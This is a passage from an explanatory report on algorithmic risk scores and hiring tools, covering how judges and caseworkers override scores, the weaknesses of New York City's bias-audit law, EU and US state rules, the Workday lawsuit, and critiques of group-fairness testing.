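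In this simple version of the theory, the officer's gap after seeing the prediction with ethnicity is

w × true gap + (1 − w) × believed gap, where w = nτ² / (nτ² + 2σ²).

n is the number of past records, τ is the officer's uncertainty about each group's average, and σ is how much individuals vary. With more records, w approaches 1 and her gap approaches the true one. If she is certain she is right, τ is zero and the records never change her mind.

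The result also holds only if the decision-maker's prejudice is a mistaken belief, not a dislike of the group, and the records are sound. In the two-postcode town, where the labels were biased, a score that used ethnicity would have given a prejudiced officer false evidence for her view.

To test the theory, Gillis and colleagues paid 1,241 people recruited online to guess how others had done on a short maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with an average score for other test-takers. Some participants, chosen at random, saw an average for men and women combined, while the rest saw one for the test-taker's own gender. Women had done better on average, but participants who saw combined averages rated men higher. Those who saw separate averages rated men and women about equally.

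These preliminary results only partly support the theory. Women in the sample were less likely than men to have a degree. When the researchers compared men and women of similar age and education, participants who saw combined averages rated them about the same. Showing separate averages for men and women raised women's ratings above men's, which was more accurate but widened the gap between people with similar profiles. Participants seem to have misjudged how education and age relate to maths results for each gender, rather than marked women down for being women.

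### Bail in Kentucky

Researchers have studied how American judges respond to risk scores in real cases. In Kentucky, the score used from March 2011 added up points for 12 questions, such as whether the defendant already had a case pending. Judges learned only whether the total was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law recommended that they set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that about 90 per cent of cases fell into those two categories, but that judges had released only 32 per cent of these defendants without money bail before the law.

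The law added a recommendation without changing the score, so Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could estimate the effect of the recommendation itself. High-risk cases, which received no recommendation, served as the comparison. Lenient decisions (those without money bail) rose by 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk cases. Some judges may have begun to look at the risk levels only because of the law. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in cases near the cut-off. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors at all, although judges almost certainly knew already that these people were low risk. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation can share the blame if the defendant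 commits a crime.

Judges still overrode the recommendation often. In a brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018), Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac calculate that full compliance would have raised the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. It actually rose from 63 to 67 per cent. (This figure also counts people who paid money bail, so it can change less than the share of lenient decisions.)

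The Intercept (2020) describes a 2019 finding that Kentucky judges overrode moderate scores to set cash bail more often for Black defendants. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, attribute the wider racial gaps found in bail studies largely to regional differences in how much judges used the scores. The Kentucky finding therefore does not necessarily mean that individual judges treated the races differently.

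Suppose judges in two counties give lenient bail to 30 per cent of low-risk defendants of each race. After a new recommendation, the rural judges raise this to 50 per cent for each race, and the city judges change nothing.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Lenient bail before | Lenient bail after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural county | 900 | 100 | 30% | 50% |
| City county | 300 | 300 | 30% | 30% |

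Across both counties, the share of defendants given lenient bail rises to 45 per cent for white defendants but only 35 per cent for Black defendants. The recommendation has created this ten-point gap even though each judge treats both races alike. Persuading the city judges to follow the recommendation would close the gap, but training judges to avoid racial bias would not.

### Sentencing in Virginia

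In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies such as drug offences, fraud and larceny. Defendants who scored below a cut-off received a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison, but judges could ignore it. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the people the score recommended for diversion, and one judge told interviewers that using the score was like going to a psychic.

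Stevenson and Doleac measured the effect on racial gaps by comparing eligible and ineligible cases before and after the score was introduced. They found no change statewide, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a 12 per cent rise in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Black defendants had higher scores, but judges had already been sentencing them more harshly without a score, so introducing it did not necessarily widen the gap.

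The racial gap in sentencing did widen among the half of judges who seemed to respond most to the score. Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 per cent relative to white defendants', and their chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points, though the second estimate is only weakly significant. The gap widened partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more likely to override high scores and be lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same scores. In an appendix to a later version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report that Black defendants received sentences about 12 per cent longer than others with the same risk score and recommended sentence before the same judge.

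Judges also used their discretion to protect young defendants. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so defendants under 23 received high risk scores, but many judges consider them less culpable. At the same score and recommended sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert them from incarceration than older defendants. Using the score still raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older people's. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 percentage points.

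Full compliance would not necessarily have helped Black defendants either. In the main simulation, it raised their chance of incarceration by 3.7 points relative to white defendants, but the effect disappeared when Stevenson and Doleac assumed short jail terms for some low-risk defendants. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

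Yi-Jen Ho's larger study of the state, described in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, covered more than 50,000 convictions. Judges had traditionally treated women more leniently than men, and Ho found that the recommendations narrowed that gap. But judges declined recommended alternatives to jail more often for Black defendants, who ended up with jail terms about a month longer than those of similar white defendants. Stevenson and Doleac had found no significant racial difference among people recommended for diversion, perhaps because their study included fewer cases.

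Ho also reports that 14 per cent of people reoffended when judges accepted a recommended alternative to jail, compared with 26 per cent when judges jailed the person instead. He concludes that following the recommendations reduces reoffending. But judges may have recognised some of the riskier people whom the score had missed, so the comparison cannot show that the overrides were mistakes.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

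Before-and-after studies can confuse the effect of a score with other changes in the courts. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes how researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this by randomly choosing the cases in which judges saw a score called the Public Safety Assessment. The study ran for 30 months between 2017 and 2019. The judge either released the defendant on a signature or required cash bail.

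In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai and colleagues analysed preliminary data from the trial. Showing judges the score had little effect on racial differences in their decisions but seemed to widen an existing gender difference.

One possible reason for the small effect on race is that judges often reach the same decision without the score. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, reports that judges who saw the assessment followed its recommendation 70 per cent of the time. But in a later analysis of the Dane County trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), judges who did not see the score still agreed with it on signature release in 54 per cent of all cases, and they will have agreed with it on cash bail in some others. In a further 21 per cent of cases, they chose signature release when the score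 would have recommended cash bail.

The trial may also understate the effect of a score that every judge sees every day. The same judges handled cases with and without the score, so what they learned from one case could influence the next. And the type of bail does not determine who is released, because not everyone can pay.

Laboratory studies also suggest that people hold on to their own judgements. In one study described in *Man and machine*, participants changed their prediction in only 7 per cent of cases after receiving an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen, advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect on high-risk defendants differed by race. A brief from UMass Chan Medical School reviews 21 articles on risk scores in the legal system and finds little evidence that the scores lead to different treatment by race or ethnicity, but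 only five of the articles explicitly tested for disparate impact.

A score can also affect rich and poor defendants differently. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, found that adopting a bail score led judges to release more people without a financial bond, mainly poor defendants. In an experiment with hypothetical sentencing cases, which Stevenson and Doleac cite, risk information instead led practising judges to widen the gap between social classes. A low score at a bail hearing is an argument against demanding money, which helps people who have none, but the same kind of information at sentencing may draw attention to a defendant's poverty.

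### Child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores reports of possible child abuse or neglect, and a worker decides whether the county should investigate. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) estimated that decisions based on the score alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated. With workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. Workers told the researchers they considered the whole situation and adjusted for the tool's limitations.

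Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) instead compared the county before and after it introduced the tool, and found that the racial gap in the share of cases opened for services had narrowed. The previous study covers a different stage of the process and compares workers with a hypothetical county that always follows the score, so its result depends on the threshold set for that county. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's result depends on the county's own past, when other policies may also have differed. For example, if the gap in investigations had been 5 points before the tool, workers could have cut the score's gap from 20 points to 9 and families would still have faced more inequality than before.

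Workers can also catch outright errors. Gillis and colleagues cite research by De-Arteaga and others in which people recognised and overrode incorrect risk scores. They also describe a trial by Grimon and Mills, who randomised social workers' access to an algorithm that predicts maltreatment. Workers with the tool paid more attention to information the algorithm did not consider, and fewer children ended up in hospital. The tool apparently helped because workers could leave part of the assessment to it and concentrate on the rest. An evaluator who measured only how often workers followed the score would have missed this benefit.

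### Recruiters with AI recommendations

Recruiters can also reduce a model's bias without removing it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scored gender fairness, with higher scores being fairer. The algorithm's recommendations scored 0.699 at best. When recruiters chose among the recommended candidates, their choices scored 0.791, slightly below the 0.813 for recruiters who searched by hand without recommendations.

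Recruiters who first dealt with the recommendations and then searched by hand made the fairest choices, fairer than those made through a manual search alone. An unbalanced list may have prompted some recruiters to look for the people missing from it. But recruiters who use recommendations may differ from those who skip them, or may be filling different jobs, so the recommendations may not have caused the difference in fairness.

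### What an audit of the score misses

An auditor who examines only the score cannot see any of these responses. Measuring how often staff agree with it does not solve the problem, because overrides can go in either direction. Suppose a score treats two groups of 100 defendants identically:

| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Score recommends release | 60 | 60 |
| of whom judges detain | 5 | 15 |
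| Score recommends detention | 40 | 40 |
| of whom judges release | 15 | 5 |
| Released in the end | 70 | 50 |

Judges follow the score for 80 per cent of defendants in each group, and the score shows no gap between the groups, but white defendants are 20 percentage points more likely to go free. An auditor has to count harsh and lenient overrides separately to find this. The Kentucky example shows why the auditor should also compare offices or courts. To tell whether the model made matters better or worse, the auditor needs decisions from before it was introduced.

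Human review tends to narrow the gap between groups when staff know where the score goes wrong, as in Allegheny, or have their own reasons to protect a group it rates harshly, as Virginia's judges did with young defendants. It tends to widen the gap when staff accept lenient advice less readily for one group, or when the offices that ignore such advice serve most of that group.

Correcting a score can therefore introduce a new bias if staff are already compensating for the old one. If Allegheny removed the 20-point gap from its score but workers kept making the same 11-point adjustment, they would create an 11-point gap in the other direction. An organisation that changes a model has to tell the people who use it what changed, and then measure their decisions again.

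## Have laws that require bias audits reduced discrimination?

Nobody has shown that laws requiring bias audits have reduced discrimination. New York City has enforced the first such law since July 2023, and researchers still cannot tell whether job applicants there face less discrimination. Few employers have published an audit, and readers can often learn little from the figures about how an employer's own applicants fared. The European Union's rules on bias do not yet apply to most decision models, and most recent American state laws on automated decisions do not require an audit.

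### What New York requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* allows an employer to screen applicants with an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website. The auditor must not have helped develop the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors, and a vendor may commission the audit of its own product.

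The summary gives a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each of seven racial and ethnic categories, and each combination of the two. That makes 23 groups, though the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The summary does not cover age or disability.

If a tool gives applicants a score, the auditor reports the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large gap in who gets selected. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the published impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 150 of them are men, women are interviewed a third as often as men.

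The law sets no minimum impact ratio. One of the city's examples of a valid audit shows an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, based on 12 applicants. According to the city's guidance, the law does not require employers to act on such a result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

Employers also largely decide whether the law covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says it gives a score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight does not need an audit, even if the recruiter rarely opens low-scoring applicants' files.

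### How pooling can hide a bad result

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed any amount of its own data or has never used the tool before.

Suppose one employer contributes 400 applicants to a pool of 20,000.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
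|---|---|---|---|
| This employer | 100 of 200 (50%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0.50 |
| Other employers | 4,900 of 9,800 (50%) | 4,704 of 9,800 (48%) | 0.96 |
| Pool | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 4,754 of 10,000 (47.5%) | 0.95 |

An employer can publish a ratio of 0.95 even if it selects Black applicants half as often as white applicants. Bommasani and colleagues found that pooled figures also hid failures at pymetrics. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, told HR Dive that she had expected pymetrics to exemplify best practice, and that buyers tend to take an audit at face value.

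### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for bias audits in autumn 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 required notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

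The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have concluded that the law does not cover theirs. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer should have posted one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

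Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule, and several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad audit, because it could become evidence in a discrimination case that costs them more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

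Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, gathered a larger collection, the 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53 per cent of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This result is worse than the first study's, but by less than it seems, because the first study counted ratios and this one counted audits. If 2.3 per cent of ratios are below 0.8, as in the first study, and each audit reports 23 unrelated ratios, about four audits in ten will contain at least one low ratio.

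Missing information makes the results hard to interpret. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the city forbids auditors to estimate it from names or addresses. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how far the unknown applicants could change each result. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and another x applicants have no recorded group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

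s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

Suppose a tool selects 60 per cent of white applicants and 200 of 400 Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.83. If 100 more applicants did not state their race, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, and the ratio from 0.67 to 1. In the real audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, which assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to the same group. The figure was 28 per cent when the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

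Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rules allow artificial "test data" if an employer has too few records, and 16 per cent of the audit reports used it. In one case a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the audit could not show how the tool treats people.

### Weak enforcement

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, mostly waited for complaints, but applicants can rarely know that a tool scored them, let alone whether it needed an audit. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Operators on the city's complaints line misdirected 75 per cent of the test calls made by the Comptroller's staff. The department had reviewed 32 companies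 and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the department in general. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in June 2025.

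### The European Union's rules on biased data

Article 10 of the EU's 2024 AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many models used for hiring, credit and welfare. Their developers must examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The article does not specify a fairness measure or set a threshold.

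To look for ethnic bias, a developer needs to know people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally forbids organisations to process. As adopted in 2024, Article 10 makes an exception if the data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and nothing else would work, including artificial or anonymised data. The developer has to restrict access, may not pass the data on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. (Sex and age do not count as sensitive data, so the ordinary rules apply to them.)

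A drawback of the duty to delete is that a developer who wants to check a correction again a year later will have to collect the data again. Later checks matter because a correction that works on past records can fail on new applicants, as Amsterdam's pilot showed.

The details of how to test are left to technical standards. The European standards bodies are drafting one on managing bias, prEN 18283. Standards are voluntary, but once the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the duties it covers. The Netherlands also has a non-binding technical agreement on profiling algorithms, which select people for checks.

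In most of these areas, developers may assess their own systems without an outside auditor. They must tell customers, where appropriate, how a system performs for particular groups, but need not tell the public.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them, so there are no results to judge yet. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Existing equality law already applies to decision models, and two European bodies used it in 2025 to find that Meta's delivery of job adverts discriminated by sex.

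### The federal retreat in the United States

New York's law relies on others to act on a bad audit. According to Wright and colleagues, its designers expected the risk of a federal investigation to push employers towards fairer tools. That risk has shrunk since the executive order of April 2025 against disparate-impact liability. The order led to the changes in credit and employment rules described at the start, and to further changes. The Associated Press reported that in September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its civil rights rules for organisations it funds, such as police forces.

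This weakens the audits, because a ratio of 0.6 is now less likely to lead to a federal investigation. It may also give employers less reason to hide such a ratio. But private plaintiffs can still sue, so publishing a bad result remains risky.

### What the states require now

Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 that required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It never took effect. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026. The new law, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Yeh (2026) summarises its duties in a report for Taiwan's Sun Media. Organisations must tell people when they use automated technology in an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a public benefit. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation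 has 30 days to explain it and the technology's role in it. The person can correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law.

These rights may help a person whose file contains a mistake. For example, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used in refusing them a loan. But an applicant who sees only her own file cannot tell whether the bank refuses women more often than men.

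Enforcement may also be lenient at first. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission by the US Chamber of Commerce, the attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. The Chamber wants that promise written into the rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against the earlier act had led to a suspension of enforcement.

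Other states regulate employers' use of AI more directly. Illinois forbids uses that have a discriminatory effect, including the use of postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. The law took effect in January 2026, according to AI Law Tracker. California's employment rules do not require an audit, but since October 2025 they have made evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to an employer's defence against a discrimination claim. In October 2026, Connecticut stopped employers from using AI as a defence, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

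| Law | Duty to test for bias | Duty to publish results by group | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, yearly, by an independent auditor | Yes | July 2023 (enforcement) |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Yes, by the developer | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | No, but forbids discriminatory effects | No | January 2026 |
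| California, employment rules | No, but testing counts as evidence | No | October 2025 |

### The case against Workday

The most important American test of a vendor's responsibility is the lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has a disability, sued Workday in 2023, saying that employers using its software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor could be liable as an agent of the employers it serves, whereas Local Law 144 places no duty on vendors. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim of age discrimination.

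In her most recent major ruling, in June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss further claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). These claims arise under California's employment discrimination law (Morgan, 2026, *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit*). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's law did not apply. The judge called this "odd" because it seemed to imply that the company was subject to the laws of every other state and country instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

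On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability. In the filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that there is no evidence its AI scored the people in the age claim, and that each customer turns on and configures the features itself. According to Mills, the hearing on the age claim is on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

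Workday's argument is hard to reconcile with New York's rule on pooling. If customers use a tool so differently that a court cannot judge their applicants' claims together, an average across those customers is also a poor guide to what any one of them does. The plaintiffs, by contrast, need enough similarity between employers to bring one case. If they fail, thousands of people would have to sue separately, which few could afford.

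### Published audits, changed models, changed outcomes

There is good evidence that the law led some employers to publish audits, but Gerchick and colleagues found audits from only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies.

There is much less evidence that anyone changed a model. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that others have avoided the tools altogether. Applicants gain from this only if recruiters are less biased than the tools, and the law does not require audits of recruiters. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 reports with results for both 2023 and 2024, but without version numbers they could not interpret changes in the ratios.

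No study shows that hiring outcomes changed. Even a steady improvement in published ratios would prove little, because employers choose whether to publish. Suppose 20 employers post an audit in the first year and ten of them have a ratio below 0.8. On their lawyers' advice, eight of those ten post nothing the next year. The share of published audits with a low ratio falls from 50 to 17 per cent, although no model has changed.

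A better study would use complete records from vendors to compare applicants for jobs in New York with applicants for similar jobs elsewhere, before and after July 2023. The pymetrics records show that such data exist, but they end in December 2022.

### Are audit mandates worth having?

The best argument for a mandate is that it makes public information that employers and vendors would otherwise keep private. Before Local Law 144, outsiders had to rely on companies that volunteered, as pymetrics did. The weaknesses of the audits published under the law are known only because employers had to publish them. A mandate also gives employers a reason to ask vendors for figures before buying, and it creates work for auditors, who may improve with practice.

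Critics reply that employers can comply with the law without learning anything. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can therefore choose the auditor who asks for the least. A weak audit may do harm if it reassures people. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared tools had "passed" even though the race or sex of most applicants was missing. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

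An audit does not protect an employer in court, and many employers seem to fear that it will help the people who sue them. Legislators could offer some legal protection to employers that publish their audits, but a broad protection would also protect employers that know their tool is biased and keep using it. A safer law would protect only employers that correct the problem within a fixed time and show new results from real applicants.

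Requiring every tool to reach a ratio of 0.8 would give the audit a consequence. But pymetrics already held its models to that standard before use, and some still fell below it with real applicants. A fixed limit would also encourage employers to pool their data until the average passes. In the United States, it could face the Justice Department's objection that such limits pressure employers to discriminate by race.

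Most of the other flaws are easier to fix. The city could cover every tool that scores applicants, whatever weight the employer claims to give the score. It could require audits to report results for each employer and type of job, at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send their audits to the regulator, which would keep them all in one public place. Employers could then not replace or remove a bad audit unnoticed, and researchers could follow the same tool from year to year.

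## Is equal treatment between groups the right thing to test for?

Most audits of decision models, including those that New York requires, compare how a model treats different groups. Several critics consider this the wrong test, because a model can treat groups equally and still do harm.

One of them is Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning and calls the experience a "half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment". He thinks a decade of work on algorithmic fairness has prevented little harm. He accepts three partial successes: Meta's correction of its adverts, Amazon's decision to scrap its biased CV-screening tool, and changes that British police made to a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poor neighbourhoods. He adds that none of these would have happened without public scrutiny and legal pressure. He believes the real problem lay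 elsewhere in most other cases.

### Does the model work at all?

Suppose a hiring tool gives applicants random scores and the employer interviews the top fifth. On average, this selects a fifth of the suitable people and a fifth of the unsuitable people in every group. The impact ratio is 1 and the error rates are equal across groups, so the tool passes the audit even though its scores are unrelated to suitability.

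Narayanan suspects that some real products come close to this. Journalists at Bavarian Broadcasting tested Retorio, software that rates job candidates from videos. The same video scored much higher after they digitally added a bookshelf to the background or glasses to the candidate's face. Vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let independent auditors check whether the scores predict job performance.

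Public bodies have the same problem. Rotterdam used a model that ranked welfare recipients for fraud investigations based on 315 pieces of information. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) reports that the city's own evaluation found the model only marginally more accurate than picking people at random.

Under discrimination law, whether a model works becomes relevant only once someone has found a gap between groups. Weerts (2026) explains in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, that a selection rule is discriminatory if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage and does not achieve its purpose. The random hiring tool produces no gap, so this law does not require the employer to show that the scores are meaningful.

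Narayanan argues that such a tool still harms applicants, because it makes their chances depend on guessing what a machine will score highly. Employers use these tools mostly for low-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, so the harm falls mainly on poorer people. An audit of a single tool can't detect this, because people who apply for better-paid jobs are never assessed by the tool and so are missing from its data.

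Checking validity alone would not be enough either. The US health-risk score predicted costs accurately but still missed sick Black patients. An employer could check both validity and equal treatment by hiring a few low scorers at random and comparing their later work with that of high scorers, separately for each group.

### When is a gap unjust?

Weerts argues that fairness measures can reveal a difference between groups but cannot show whether it is justified. In her hiring example, a tool selects 60 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women. Much of the gap disappears when she compares applicants with similar experience, but this excuses the employer only if the job requires that experience.

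Somebody also has to decide whom to compare. To check whether fraud inspections of small firms in one trade discriminate by ethnic origin, an auditor should compare the owners of inspected firms with the owners of other firms in that trade, not with the Dutch population. Somebody must also decide how large a gap is too large, because the American four-fifths rule does not apply in the Netherlands and Dutch law has no general threshold.

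Even if a model serves a legitimate aim and no less harmful alternative exists, a Dutch court would still ask whether the benefit justifies the disadvantage to the group. Weerts gives the example of a fraud model that treats the use of cash as a warning sign. Some people find this proportionate, while others think the link with fraud is too weak, since there are many honest reasons to pay in cash. Better data could show how strong the link is, but someone would still have to judge whether it is strong enough to justify the disadvantage.

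Weerts interviewed 14 data professionals at Dutch public and semi-public organisations. All of them compared selection rates and, where possible, error rates, but none used the technical corrections from the research literature. Several thought that judgements about proportionality should not be left to them.

Narayanan considers many of these questions political. In 2016, white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in a neighbourhood where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas based on cost and efficiency. No formula can determine how far a company should make up for a country's history of segregation. But people could debate this only because journalists had compared the two groups' access to the service.

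The institute that commissioned Weerts's report, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, gives such comparisons more force than New York's law does. Its guidance for organisations, *Samenvatting Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026), advises them to leave out a variable if they have too little data to tell whether it disadvantages a group. If an organisation can't stop an algorithm from selecting a protected group too often without justification, it must not use the algorithm.

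### Audits that begin too late

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit may certify an unequal policy if it begins after an institution has chosen the model's objective. They want auditors to ask who defined the problem and what alternatives they considered, who controls the data and the model, who is harmed by errors, and who can contest a decision.

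Narayanan argues that even if COMPAS had produced equal error rates for Black and white defendants, courts using it for bail decisions would still have been detaining people for crimes they had not committed. He cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. They concluded that even a short detention does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime can justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people with such a risk.

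Corbett-Davies and Goel set a detention threshold by weighing the harm of detention against its benefit. If people consider a month in jail as bad as being robbed, even certainty that a defendant would commit one robbery during that month is not enough to justify detaining them.

However, an auditor can examine the objective too. The researchers who audited the health-risk score started long after its developer had chosen to predict costs, and their main finding was about that choice. They could test it because they had records of patients' illnesses as well as their costs. An auditor hired by an employer to calculate impact ratios has neither the data nor the instructions to do this, so the objection does apply to narrow audits.

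An auditor also has no authority to decide whether the state should detain people before trial or profile welfare claimants. The Staatscommissie, the Dutch state commission against discrimination and racism, finds that public bodies often present profiling as a technical choice, without an explicit democratic decision on whether it is desirable. An auditor can at least report when no such decision has been made.

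### The right to appeal

Many people suffer because they cannot get a mistake corrected. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which led the government to resign in January 2021, the authorities used an automated system to accuse people of fraud. Narayanan writes that such systems often rely on flawed data and leave people no opportunity to appeal. The tax authority's approach was also discriminatory, because it hit parents of non-Dutch origin harder. But treating all parents equally would only have spread the false accusations more evenly.

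Organisations resist appeals because handling them requires staff, which reduces the savings from automation. Narayanan has repeatedly seen vendors promise full automation and then, when errors occur, point to fine print requiring a human to make the final decision.

Comparing groups is still necessary when people can appeal a model's decisions. Suppose a model wrongly stops the benefits of 50 people in each of two groups. In the first group, 40 appeal and win. In the second, where fewer people speak the official language well, only 10 do. The model made the same number of mistakes in each group, but 10 people in the first group and 40 in the second remain without their benefits. The office will notice this difference only if it counts successful appeals by group.

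### Should governments stop profiling people?

Amnesty International recommends that states prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, social security and migration, even if a human makes the final decision. It wants public authorities to stop using these systems even before a ban exists. In other fields, it asks for safeguards such as transparency and a way to obtain redress.

The recommendation is based on 133 peer-reviewed publications and on earlier investigations by Amnesty and others in nine countries. Amnesty did not investigate new individual cases. It argues that data about people reflect past discrimination and that nobody can reliably measure a person's risk of committing fraud or crime, so profiles inevitably single out marginalised groups. Human review does not solve this, because the profile has already made someone a suspect by then.

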